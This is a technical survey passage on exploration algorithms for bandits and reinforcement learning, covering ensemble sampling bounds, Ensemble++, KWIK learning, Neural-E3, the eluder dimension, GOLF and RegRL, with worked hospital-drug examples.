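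Thompson sampling also loses reward more slowly in the haystack, where RegCB loses about 900 within several thousand patients. Suppose the risky drug works for just one of the 1,000 kinds of patient or for none, with each possibility equally likely. Thompson sampling then draws a model in which the drug works for the current patient only about once in every 1,000 patients. Over 10,000 patients, it tries the drug about ten times and loses about 9, but a full search would take around a million patients.

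With linear rewards and Gaussian uncertainty, the posterior is Gaussian, and a few matrix operations update it. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network, so *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) replaces it with a finite set of models.

### Random priors and perturbed rewards

Ensemble sampling works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ models from the prior before collecting any data.
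2. In each round, pick one member at random and take the action that it predicts will earn the most.
3. Observe the reward, and make a separate copy of it for every member. Add fresh random noise to each copy, with the same variance as the noise in real rewards.
4. Update every member on its own copy, and return to step 2.

Only one member chooses the action, but all learn from the result. The random starting models serve the same purpose as random prior functions in deep networks.

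For linear rewards, the update has an exact form. Suppose an action with feature vector $a_t$ earns $r_t=a_t^\top\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With $\tilde\theta_{t,m}$ for the parameters of member $m$ and $w_{t,m}$ for the noise added to its copy of the reward, the update is

$$\Sigma_{t+1}=\Bigl(\Sigma_t^{-1}+\frac{a_ta_t^\top}{\sigma^2}\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad
\tilde\theta_{t+1,m}=\Sigma_{t+1}\Bigl(\Sigma_t^{-1}\tilde\theta_{t,m}+\frac{a_t\,(r_t+w_{t,m})}{\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

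The matrix $\Sigma_t$ is the posterior covariance, which all members share. The second equation averages a member's old parameters with its noisy copy of the reward, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

For a single drug, with prior and noise variances of 1, the variance between members after $n$ rewards is the correct $1/(n+1)$, as it was for straight lines with random priors. The starting values contribute only $1/(n+1)^2$ to this variance, and the added noise contributes the rest. Without that noise, the standard deviation between members after 99 rewards would be 0.01, although the estimate typically has an error of about 0.1.

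If the members converge this early, the learner stops exploring. Suppose the hospital has given each of two drugs 99 times, and B's estimated reward is 0.1 higher than A's. This is weak evidence that B is better. If the drugs were equally good, B would be at least that far ahead 24 per cent of the time. With added noise, each member has a 24 per cent chance of favouring A. Without it, the chance is less than one in a trillion, so the learner would give B to practically every later patient. With several features, leaving out the noise changes the covariance between members from $\Sigma_t$ to $\Sigma_t\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_t$, which is too small in every direction the learner has explored.

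Lu and Van Roy prove that the members are independent draws from the posterior if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In ensemble sampling, however, the members determine the actions. Noise from an early round stays in a member's parameters and influences which data the learner collects later, so the members are no longer independent draws. Adding fresh noise to the entire history in every round would remove this dependence, but the computation per round would grow with the length of the history.

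### How many members are enough?

Suppose a drug has a 5 per cent chance of being the best, and the members are independent draws from the posterior. The chance that none of ten members ranks it first is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. This falls to 21 per cent with 30 members and about 0.6 per cent with 100.

Thompson sampling could also miss the drug in any particular ten rounds, but it draws a new model each time and would try the drug about once in 20 rounds. An ensemble keeps the same members, so if none of them ranks the drug highest, the learner doesn't try it and gets no data that could raise their estimates of it. It will try the drug only if poor results lower the members' estimates for the other options. The learner can also try the drug too often. If one of the ten members happens to rank it highest, the learner tries it in 10 per cent of rounds, twice as often as Thompson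 sampling would.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes small ensembles as greedier than large ones, so they can do better over a short period but are more likely to settle on an inferior action. Lu and Van Roy tested how many members a learner needs to keep its average regret per round within 0.03 of Thompson sampling's after 2,000 rounds. The required number of members grew more slowly than the number of actions.

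Proving such a result was difficult. Lu and Van Roy published a theorem in which the required ensemble size grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) found an error in the last step of the proof. The proof takes the regret of the actions Thompson sampling would choose given the data that ensemble sampling collected, and treats it as the regret of running Thompson sampling from the start. The two can differ because Thompson sampling would have collected different data.

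For $K$ actions with $d$ features, Qin and colleagues prove that the regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\iota\sqrt{dT\,\mathbb H(A_*)}+\eta\,T\sqrt{\frac{K\log(6TM)}{M}} .$$

Here $\mathbb H(A_*)$ is the entropy of the best action under the prior, while $\iota$ and $\eta$ depend mainly on the scale of the rewards. The first term is a known bound for Thompson sampling. The second accounts for using an ensemble of $M$ members, and it stops dominating when $M$ reaches about $KT/d$. With 1,000 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, $KT/d$ is a million members. Thompson sampling itself would draw only 10,000 models, one per round.

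This is a bound on Bayesian regret, which is an average over problems drawn from the prior. Later bounds hold with high probability for any true parameters of limited size. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced the ensemble size to order $d\log T$ by randomly reversing the sign of the chosen member's perturbation, but its regret bound was still worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of about $d$. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) removed both the sign reversal and the extra factor. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) then reduced the ensemble size further. The table omits constants, as well as logarithmic factors in the regret.

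| Year of result | Order of ensemble size | Size for $d=10$, $K=1{,}000$, $T=10{,}000$ | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $KT/d$ | 1,000,000 | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, averaged over the prior |
| 2023 | $d\log T$ | 92 | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ |
| February 2026 | $d\log T$ | 92 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| September 2026 | $d\log d+d\log\log T$ | 45 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, or $d\sqrt{T\log K}$ for $K$ actions |

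The proof by Janz and colleagues depends on optimism, as RegCB's does. They show that, with high probability, at least a tenth of the members have a large enough perturbation in any given direction throughout the run. So whatever the best action is, the learner has at least a 10 per cent chance in each round of following a member that doesn't underestimate the best achievable reward. If that member's action earns less than predicted, the result corrects the estimate.

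The theorem's constants are far too large to guide practice. It requires at least $2{,}000\,d\log(n/\delta)$ members for $n$ rounds, and its bound then fails with probability at most $4\delta$. In the table's example, with $\delta=0.01$, that is about 276,000 members. The theorem also multiplies the perturbations by 40 times the radius of a standard confidence region, so its algorithm explores much more than the one Lu and Van Roy designed.

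Janz and colleagues also prove that an ensemble with $d/2$ members or fewer can fail completely. If the actions are all the points in a $d$-dimensional ball, there is a true parameter for which, with probability at least one half, regret is always at least a quarter of the number of rounds. This happens because an ensemble with $m$ members can explore at most $m$ of the $d$ dimensions. For example, suppose an ensemble has one member, the actions are steps of up to one metre in any direction on a plane, and the member's random starting parameters point north. The member rates a step north as best, and the reward for that step gives information only about the north–south direction. The added noise also changes the parameters only along that line, so the learner will go north or south forever, even if the reward is to the east.

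Hwang and Oh get closer to this limit by occasionally replacing the accumulated noise. Their algorithm tracks how much data it has in each direction. When the amount in any direction has about doubled since the last replacement, it draws new perturbations for every member to match the current uncertainty, while keeping all the real rewards. With the settings in their theorem, 30 features and 10,000 rounds would require at most 71 replacements. Fewer members are enough because the proof only has to control the dependence between noise and actions from one replacement to the next.

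In a test on a problem of that size, with the number of members chosen from the formulas without the large constants, the algorithm used 178 members and ordinary ensemble sampling used 553. Their regret was similar, and the algorithm took 0.180 seconds instead of 0.259.

### Following a mixture of members

The learner can also get more out of a small ensemble by mixing its members. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, keep one ordinary estimate $\mu_t$ and a matrix $\mathbf A_t$ with $M$ columns. Each column holds one member's deviation from the estimate, divided by $\sqrt M$. In each round the learner draws a list of $M$ random weights $\zeta_t$ and acts on the parameters

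$$\theta_t=\mu_{t-1}+\mathbf A_{t-1}\zeta_t .$$

The update for each column is the same as in ensemble sampling, except that it uses only the random noise, and the real reward is used to update $\mu_t$. If the learner gives all the weight to one randomly chosen column, it follows a single member again. If it uses Gaussian weights instead, it can act on parameters that no single member has.

Suppose the ordinary estimate puts drug B 0.16 ahead of drug A. Among ten members, five shift the comparison by 0.1 towards A and five by 0.1 towards B. Every member still favours B, so ordinary ensemble sampling would never choose A. With Gaussian weights, the learner treats the ten members as a sample from a bell curve and draws the shift from the whole curve. The shift then has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 0.16 in A's favour about 5 per cent of the time. The posterior has this shape when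 rewards are linear and uncertainty is Gaussian, but for other models the bell curve is an extra assumption.

Li and colleagues prove that with order $d\log T$ columns, the covariance of these draws stays between $1/2$ and $3/2$ times the true posterior covariance throughout the run. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ in general and $d\sqrt{T\log K}$ for $K$ actions, the same as for Thompson sampling. Their bound for following a single member is much worse, because their analysis guarantees only a $1/(2M)$ chance that the member is optimistic. Part of this gap comes from the method of proof, since Janz and colleagues later raised the guaranteed chance to $1/10$.

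In a test with linear rewards, 50 features and 10,000 actions, eight members nearly matched Thompson sampling with half the computation of ordinary ensemble sampling. The theorem would require more than 70,000 members for 50 features. The test doesn't contradict the result by Janz and colleagues, even though eight is well below half the number of dimensions. In their example, every action lies in the direction of some member's parameters, whereas an action from a random list usually points partly in all 50 directions, so its reward carries some information about each. The number of members needed to match Thompson sampling grew in proportion to the number of features and hardly changed with the number of actions.

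### From linear rewards to neural networks

All these bounds assume that the reward is linear in known features. Janz and colleagues cite a 2025 extension by Sun, Wang and Xu to generalised linear models, in which the expected reward is a fixed curve applied to a linear score. Qin and colleagues suggest that their own bound could be extended to neural networks, because it covers Gaussian processes with a finite number of actions, and very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave approximately like Gaussian processes. They leave the rest of the proof to future work.

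The evidence for the neural versions of ensemble sampling and Ensemble++ therefore comes from experiments. Lu and Van Roy first tried problems with 100 actions in which a single artificial neuron determined the expected reward. An ensemble of ten members had lower regret than the best-tuned ε-greedy learner, and 50 members reduced regret by orders of magnitude. On a network with 50 hidden units, ensemble sampling beat both ε-greedy and dropout, which obtains varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some units. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* reports that as few as 30 members did very well on a problem of the same design.

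The setup of these tests favoured ensembles. The researchers drew the true network's weights from the same prior as the members' starting weights, so the prior was correct. They also gave the members nearly the same architecture as the true network, so realisability held almost exactly. A hospital modelling real patients could not count on either condition.

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. In their neural version, the members share one feature-extracting network and differ only in their last layer. This saves computation, but the members can't disagree about a feature that the shared network doesn't extract. After each round, the program takes a fixed number of training steps on a limited store of recent data, so the time per round doesn't grow.

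The experiments compared Ensemble++ with a greedy learner, with Ensemble+, which uses random prior functions, and with EpiNet, which adds a small network to represent uncertainty. On a problem with quadratic rewards, the regret of Ensemble++ levelled off, while the regret of the other methods kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Ensemble++ also did best on a simulated neural problem and on Shuttle, a classification dataset. The Shuttle test follows a design from *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), which compared Bayesian neural networks for Thompson sampling.

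The most realistic test used GPT-2, a language model, to moderate online posts. The reward was 1 for publishing an acceptable post, −0.5 for publishing hate speech, and 0.5 for blocking any post. The best policy is therefore to publish when the chance of hate speech is below one third. The learner finds out whether a post was hateful only by publishing it, so a learner that becomes too cautious too early will stop getting the evidence that could correct it. Ensemble++ outperformed Ensemble+ by 5 per cent. Li and colleagues could not include EpiNet in this test. No exact posterior was available either, so the result doesn't show how close Ensemble++ came to true Thompson sampling.

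### A bonus from random targets

A learner can also use all the members in every round, as Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration*, do. They start from LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward in proportion to the width

$$\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x},$$

where $x$ is the action's feature vector and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that summarises all past actions. For a million features, this matrix has a trillion entries, which is too many to store and invert.

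Ash and colleagues estimate the width with an ensemble trained on random targets. Each member is a linear model fit to its own set of targets, one drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution for each past action. If the learner has tried an action many times, the targets average out and the predictions for it are close to zero, but they can be far from zero for an action it has hardly tried. When each action has its own estimate, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.5 after four trials and 0.1 after 100. For linear models with newly drawn targets, the standard deviation is exactly LinUCB's width.

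The bonus for an action is a constant times the largest absolute prediction by any member:

$$\text{bonus}(x)=\beta\,\max_{j\le M}\bigl|\langle x,w_j\rangle\bigr| ,$$

where $w_j$ holds the parameters of member $j$. A single member would be unreliable, because its prediction is smaller than its standard deviation 68 per cent of the time. The largest of ten independent predictions is that small only 2 per cent of the time. More members also make the bonus larger. Its median is 1.8 standard deviations with ten members and 3.4 with 1,000, so a very large ensemble can explore too much unless the learner reduces $\beta$.

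The members of this ensemble learn nothing about rewards, which a separate model estimates. Their disagreement depends only on which actions the learner has tried. In the three-drug example, C can therefore have the largest bonus, but the learner will choose it only if the bonus makes up for C's low estimated reward.

Ash and colleagues tested the method on 50 actions, one with an average reward of 0.75 and the others with 0.25. Larger ensembles had lower regret, up to a point. For linear bandits with at most $A$ actions per round, they prove a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T\log A}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, with an ensemble whose size grows only with $\log T$ and not with $d$. The bound requires the learner to draw new random targets for the entire history in every round. If the list of actions never changes, the learner can redraw the targets only occasionally, much as Hwang and Oh's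 algorithm replaces its perturbations.

The version that needs the least computation draws each target once and keeps it, which makes it practical for large networks. Ash and colleagues prove a regret bound for this version only when each action has a separate estimate. They conjecture that the bound extends to linear bandits, where the old targets and the learner's later choices depend on each other, as they do in ensemble sampling.

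## Why are multi-step decision problems harder?

In a Markov decision process, unlike a bandit problem, earlier choices determine which choices the learner has later. Suppose standard care for an illness earns an average reward of 0.6. A new drug works only after a preparatory operation, which earns nothing by itself. The ensemble members agree about the operation, because surgeons have performed it for years, but half of them predict a reward of 0.2 for the drug and half predict 0.9. An active learner could query the drug's reward directly, but the hospital has to operate before it can test the drug.

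The operation is worth performing only because it lets the hospital find out how well the drug works. If both predictions are equally likely, the operation and the drug together give an average reward of 0.55, which is 0.05 less than standard care. But if one trial showed which prediction was right, the hospital could keep using the drug if the reward was 0.9 and return to standard care if it was 0.2. Every later patient's reward would then be 0.15 higher on average than under standard care. A learner that bases its choice only on the operation's immediate reward, or only on the disagreement about the operation, has no reason to operate.

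To recognise this advantage, the learner has to account for its uncertainty about the drug when it makes the earlier choice. In a bandit, the learner can judge an experiment by how much the ensemble members disagree about one action's reward. In a multi-step problem, it needs to know how uncertain it is about the total future reward, which depends on everything it might do and find out afterwards.

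The learner's own policy also determines which states it sees. The bounds for active learning measure error over a fixed distribution of inputs, and AdaCB's guarantee assumes that contexts come from a fixed distribution. If the hospital changes how it selects patients for the operation, different patients will reach the second stage, and a model that was accurate for the earlier patients may be wrong about the new ones.

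Visiting a state can also do harm that requesting a label can't. A radiologist charges the same for a label whatever the scan shows, but an operation can fail, and the patient can't return to their earlier condition. Most theoretical work limits this harm by dividing experience into episodes that each start afresh, so a bad choice spoils at most one episode.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

An artificial chain shows how much these differences matter. Each episode has up to 20 choices between two actions. At every position, one action leads to the next position and the other ends the episode. The only reward is 1, given after the twentieth correct choice. The learner can see which position it is in but doesn't know which action is correct.

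A learner that chooses at random gets the reward on average once every $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) episodes. Over that many episodes, it makes the first choice 1,048,576 times and the twentieth about twice, so its data are spread very unevenly across the choices.

Disagreement about an action's immediate outcome helps little. Suppose the ensemble members agree about that outcome after one trial, and the learner takes the action they disagree about more, choosing at random when tied. On its first two visits to a position, it tries each action once. From the third visit, the members agree about both actions, so it chooses at random again. It needs about 699,000 episodes on average, only a third fewer than random choice. The members may still disagree about position 15, but a score for the immediate outcome at position 1 doesn't include that disagreement.

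A learner that plans ahead needs at most 21 episodes. It remembers which actions moved it forward, uses them to reach an action it hasn't tried, and tries it. Each unsuccessful episode ends with a wrong action it hadn't tried before, and there are only 20 wrong actions. This is deep exploration, which means taking several coordinated steps to reach a place where the learner can learn something new.

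One way to produce deep exploration is to treat disagreement as a reward and add it up over the rest of the episode. If $b_h(s,a)$ is the disagreement about the immediate outcome of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the total is

$$U_h(s,a)=b_h(s,a)+\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{a'}U_{h+1}(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the learner has tried both actions at positions 1 to 12 and neither at position 13. Let $b$ be 1 for an untried action and 0 for the others, and ignore everything beyond position 13. At position 12, the correct action has a total of 1 because it leads to position 13, while the wrong one has a total of 0. The same is then true at position 11, and so on back to position 1, even though the members agree about both actions there.

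Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) make the same point about exploration bonuses in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They expect a bonus based only on errors at the current state and action to shrink too quickly for deep exploration, because it omits uncertainty about the next state.

Carrying uncertainty back can also be slow. If the learner updates each position's total only as it passes through, using the current total of the next position, new information moves back one position per episode. A discovery at position 20 then takes another 19 episodes to affect the first choice. Until then, nothing at the first position directs the learner back along the route. The calculation also cannot create uncertainty that the ensemble lacks. If all the members wrongly agree that the untried actions at position 13 lead nowhere, $b$ is zero there and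 so is the total at every earlier position.

### Answering only where hypotheses agree

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning defines the boundary between known and unknown precisely enough for a proof. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines it for a learner that receives inputs one at a time. For each one, the learner must either predict the output to within $\varepsilon$ or answer "don't know" and observe the output. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction in the run must be that accurate, and the number of "don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it also holds when the inputs depend on the learner's own changing policy.

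If the hypothesis class $H$ is finite and there is no noise, the learner can follow CAL's rule and answer "don't know" whenever two surviving hypotheses disagree. Each "don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner gives that answer at most $|H|-1$ times. Noise makes learning slower. For example, the learner needs 738 tosses, according to the bound of Li, Littman and Walsh, to estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 0.05 with 95 per cent reliability.

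A choice between three routes illustrates the benefit. Each section of a route has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner first takes the middle route, which has four sections with features (1, 1, 1), costing 3 each, and one with features (1, 0, 0), costing 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations and imply that each of the other routes costs 14, so a learner that trusts them will always take the middle route, which costs 13.

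A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. The bottom route includes a section with features (0, 1, 1), which must cost $3-1=2$ under any weights that fit the data, so the learner knows that this route costs 14. The top route includes sections with features (0, 0, 1), whose cost could be anything. The learner provisionally assumes they cost nothing, tries the top route, and finds that it costs only 12.

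Rmax, an algorithm from 2002, applies the same optimism to Markov decision processes. It treats every unknown state-action pair as if it gave the highest possible reward, and follows the policy that would be best if this were true. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) explains that any KWIK learner for the environment's model can direct exploration this way. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) does so with linear regression.

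The guarantee comes from considering how often the optimistic policy reaches something unknown. If it seldom does, the model is accurate almost everywhere the policy goes, so the policy earns about as much as the model predicts. That prediction is at least as high as the best policy's true value, apart from small errors, so the learner is already doing nearly as well as possible. If the policy often reaches something unknown, it uses up the limited number of "don't know" answers. With a limit of 738 and a 5 per cent chance of using one in each episode, the learner would run out after about 15,000 episodes.

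This argument bounds the number of episodes but not the amount of computation. For linear models without noise, the learner can use ordinary linear algebra to check whether the data determine an answer. In general, it has to compare the predictions of every hypothesis not yet ruled out. It must also solve a planning problem, which is hard when there are many states.

A learner that refuses to guess may also have to answer "don't know" very often. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if every feature in some unknown subset of $n$ features is present. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and make at most $n+1$ mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ "don't know" answers, or about a million for 40 features.

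KWIK learning works as badly with neural networks as CAL does, because the networks that fit the data almost never all agree on a new input. Standard KWIK learning also assumes realisability, meaning that the learner can represent the environment without error. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) describes this as a major limitation.

### A problem that defeats every learner

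Planning solves the chain in 21 episodes because a wrong choice has an immediate effect. Suppose instead that every episode lasts for all 20 choices. The learner sees only the choices it has made so far, and at the end it receives a reward of 1 if they match a secret sequence and 0 otherwise. The possible episodes form a tree with 1,048,576 endpoints, only one of which gives a reward of 1.

An unsuccessful episode rules out one sequence but gives no information about which of the others is correct. If all sequences are equally likely, even the best learner needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward, and 1,048,576 in the worst case. For $H$ choices the average is $(2^H+1)/2$, so each additional choice roughly doubles it.

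This is the needle-in-a-haystack problem again, but the number of sequences to search now grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The problem is just as hard when the learner knows all the transitions in advance and its hypothesis class contains the true value function. That class needs only one candidate for each possible secret sequence, so the natural logarithm of its size is 13.9, and the bounds for passive learning grow only with that logarithm. A better ensemble wouldn't help, because even if its members disagreed about every untried sequence for good reason, the learner would still have to try the sequences one at a time.

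*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) cites work from 2016 and 2020 that proves other hardness results for general function classes. It also notes that the best possible regret grows with the square root of the number of states if the problem is not otherwise restricted. A guarantee for large problems therefore has to assume some structure that the tree lacks.

### Planning to where models differ

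Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, uses disagreement instead of optimism to direct exploration. The algorithm works with dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action:

1. Keep a set of models that fit the data so far.
2. Search for the policy that makes two of these models differ most in their predictions over a whole episode.
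3. If the difference is above a threshold, follow that policy for a batch of episodes, update the set of models, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, pick any remaining model and return the policy that would earn the most if that model were true.

If $P_M^{\pi,h}$ is the distribution of states that model $M$ predicts at step $h$ under policy $\pi$, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, the search in step 2 maximises

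$$\max_{M,M'}\sum_{h=1}^{H}D\bigl(P_M^{\pi,h},P_{M'}^{\pi,h}\bigr).$$

The search runs inside the models, so it uses no real episodes. In the chain, two models might agree about positions 1 to 12 but differ about which action is correct at position 13. They make identical predictions for any policy that makes a wrong choice before position 13, so the search finds a policy that makes 12 correct choices and then tests an action at position 13.

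Two models that predict different outcomes for the same policy can't both be right, so following that policy produces evidence against at least one of them. If the models that haven't been ruled out predict similar outcomes for every policy, they also predict similar rewards. The true model is among them, so the best policy under any of them is nearly the best in reality.

Henaff proves a bound for an idealised version called DREEM, which starts with a large set of models and explicitly eliminates those that fit badly. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value with $|A|$ actions, DREEM needs a number of episodes of at most the order

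$$\frac{H^5d^2|A|^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

multiplied by logarithmic factors that depend on the numbers of models and policies. The number $d$ is the largest rank of a set of matrices, one for each step. Each matrix has a row for every policy and a column for every model, and each entry is the model's prediction error in the states that the policy visits. The rank counts how many independent patterns these errors form. It can't exceed the number of states, and it can be small even with infinitely many states if the transitions have a simple enough structure.

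For the chain, $d$ is at most 2, because at any step the learner is either still on the route or at the dead end. For the tree, $d$ is 524,288. The bound can be very loose even when $d$ is small: with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows about 20 billion episodes for the chain before the logarithmic factors, far more than random choice needs. The bound grows polynomially with the chain's length, while the number of episodes random choice needs grows exponentially, but with these numbers the bound is lower only for chains of 40 steps or more.

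DREEM is often impossible to run because it has to go through every model in the set both to eliminate models and to plan. Its proof also assumes that the set contains the true model and that the search always finds the best policy.

Neural-E3, the practical version, replaces the set of models with an ensemble of four to eight neural networks that differ in their random starting parameters and in the order of their training data. It trains the networks to reduce their errors instead of eliminating bad models, and it searches for policies approximately. For some tasks, finding a rare reward by planning would take too long even with a perfect model. For these tasks, Neural-E3 uses off-policy learning, training a separate value function on the data it collected while exploring.

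Henaff points out that the networks might all agree on a wrong prediction for an unexplored region that contains a high reward. Different starting parameters and training order made the networks vary enough in the experiments, but Henaff suggests training them to disagree on unseen inputs, as researchers had proposed for active learning and contextual bandits.

One experiment used a combination lock, a noisy relative of the chain. Each level had two good states and a dead state from which the learner could not recover. The learner had four actions, and their effects were swapped 10 per cent of the time. Henaff compared Neural-E3 with three methods that don't learn a model of the environment: DQN, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action; PPO, which adjusts a policy directly; and PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar states.

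Neural-E3 reached the highest possible reward in most of the five runs at every lock length. DQN also did well but often needed more episodes. On longer locks, PPO never found the reward, and PPO with the bonus found it only after very many episodes. In a harder version, small rewards encouraged the learner to move towards the dead states, and on longer locks only Neural-E3 found the best policy. It earned less than the other methods while exploring because it ignored the small rewards.

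In mazes that changed with every episode, Neural-E3 did about as well as a similar learner that explored at random when the maze was 5 by 5, and its advantage grew with the size of the maze. On Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Neural-E3 succeeded in under 300 episodes, while DQN needed about 1,200. The gain was smaller on Acrobot, which requires swinging up a jointed arm. These are small problems with only three to five runs each, but the maze comparison isolates the benefit of directed exploration because the two learners differed only in how they explored.

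### Limiting the number of surprises

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how many times a learner can encounter an input that its earlier data didn't prepare it for. An input $z$ is independent of earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if the class contains two functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ such that

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g_1(x_i)-g_2(x_i)\bigr)^2}\le\varepsilon
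\quad\text{but}\quad g_1(z)-g_2(z)>\varepsilon .$$

An input $z$ is independent of earlier inputs if two functions can be nearly the same on all of them and still differ at $z$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of at least $\varepsilon$.

The eluder dimension of linear functions of $d$ features is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. For thresholds on 1,000 ordered points it is 1,000, because if the points arrive from left to right, there are always two thresholds that agree on all the earlier points and disagree on the new one. The disagreement coefficient for evenly spread thresholds is only 2, because it is defined for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. The eluder dimension covers the worst possible order, which is safer when the learner's policy determines what it sees.

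Jin and colleagues apply this idea to Bellman errors. For a candidate value function $f$, the Bellman error at a state and action is

$$f_h(s,a)-\Bigl(r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E\bigl[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr),$$

the difference between the value that $f$ gives now and the value implied by the reward and by $f$ at the next step. If $f$ has no Bellman error anywhere, it is the optimal value function. The Bellman-eluder dimension measures how many times a policy can lead to a large average Bellman error when earlier policies revealed only small ones.

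The GOLF algorithm keeps every value function whose Bellman errors on the data so far are small enough. In each episode, it picks the one that predicts the highest total reward and takes the best action according to it. The expected Bellman errors along the way add up to the difference between the predicted reward and the reward the episode earns on average. A large shortfall therefore means that a function with small errors on past data has large expected errors in the new episode, and the dimension limits how often this can happen.

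For a Bellman-eluder dimension $d$ and a class of $|F|$ functions, GOLF needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^2d\log|F|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors and scaling the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The number of states doesn't appear. In the tree, $d$ is about a million, so the bound doesn't contradict the lower bound.

GOLF requires completeness as well as realisability. This means that if we take any candidate function for the next step, the values it implies for the current step must also be in the class. Because the next state is random, even a correct value function has some squared error. To tell this noise from a real Bellman error, GOLF compares each candidate with the best possible fit, which must therefore be in the class. A larger network is more likely to contain the true value function, but it isn't necessarily closer to completeness, because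 the values implied by each added function must also be in the class.

An older algorithm, OLIVE, doesn't need completeness but requires more episodes. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient in general, because both have to find the most optimistic value function not yet ruled out. For OLIVE, this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

Small networks can already violate the condition on the dimension. Suppose we write the 20 choices in the tree as numbers $x_i$ equal to 1 or −1, and the secret sequence as weights $w_i$ in the same way. A single artificial neuron can compute

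$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{20}w_ix_i-19\Bigr),$$

which is 1 for the secret sequence and 0 for every other, because one mismatch lowers the sum from 20 to 18. With different weights, the same neuron can pick out any other sequence. The eluder dimension of this one-neuron class is therefore at least 1,048,576. Training may rarely produce such functions in practice, so networks can still explore well, but then the bound doesn't explain their success.

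### Regression with hidden states

Foster and colleagues also apply the disagreement coefficient to multi-step problems in the paper that introduced AdaCB. They assume that a small number $S$ of hidden states generates everything the learner observes. For example, a hospital monitor may show a huge number of combinations of readings that come from only a few conditions. Each combination can come from only one condition, but the learner doesn't know which combinations come from the same one.

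The RegRL algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a function to the observed rewards plus an optimistic estimate of later rewards. It then takes the highest prediction that any function close enough to this fit can give. To collect data for step $h$, it follows the resulting policy until that step and then acts at random, so that it could choose any action.

A tiny change in the data can suddenly admit or exclude a function with a very high prediction. In a bandit this affects only one estimate, but in a multi-step problem that estimate also becomes the training target for the previous step. RegRL therefore considers blends of the best-fitting function with each of the others, which make the highest prediction change gradually.

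The guarantee uses a gap $\Delta$, the smallest amount of total future reward that a suboptimal action can lose. With $A$ actions, and $\theta$ for the largest value-based disagreement coefficient of any hidden state, the number of episodes is at most of the order

$$\frac{\theta^3H^6A^3S^2\log|F|}{\varepsilon\,\Delta},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The important part is the denominator, because guarantees without a gap grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.1$, $1/(\varepsilon\Delta)$ is 1,000 and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000. If $\theta$ grows as fast as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ when $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the bound becomes useless. Unlike AdaCB, RegRL then has no worst-case guarantee to fall back on.

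RegRL is far more practical to compute than GOLF. It needs only a program that solves weighted least-squares problems, and the number of calls to that program grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$. These problems can be solved exactly for linear functions, but gradient training of neural networks has no general guarantee of finding the best fit.

RegRL requires a stronger form of completeness. The function class must contain the values implied by every possible function of the next state, including functions outside the class. Foster and colleagues call this condition "rather strong", and it is hard to verify for a neural network in an unfamiliar environment. Their experiments test AdaCB on bandit problems, so they don't show how RegRL would perform if the condition failed.

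### Does the theory stop at linear functions?

GOLF and RegRL both estimate optimistic values in reinforcement learning, and their guarantees cover non-linear classes. Those guarantees were published five or six years before Wahab and colleagues wrote that theoretical results on optimistic values are "limited to the linear function approximation setting", which is wrong if taken literally. Jin and colleagues also describe an optimistic algorithm from 2020 for any class with a low eluder dimension, under a stronger completeness assumption than their own. DREEM's guarantee isn't a counterexample, because DREEM explores by disagreement rather than optimism.

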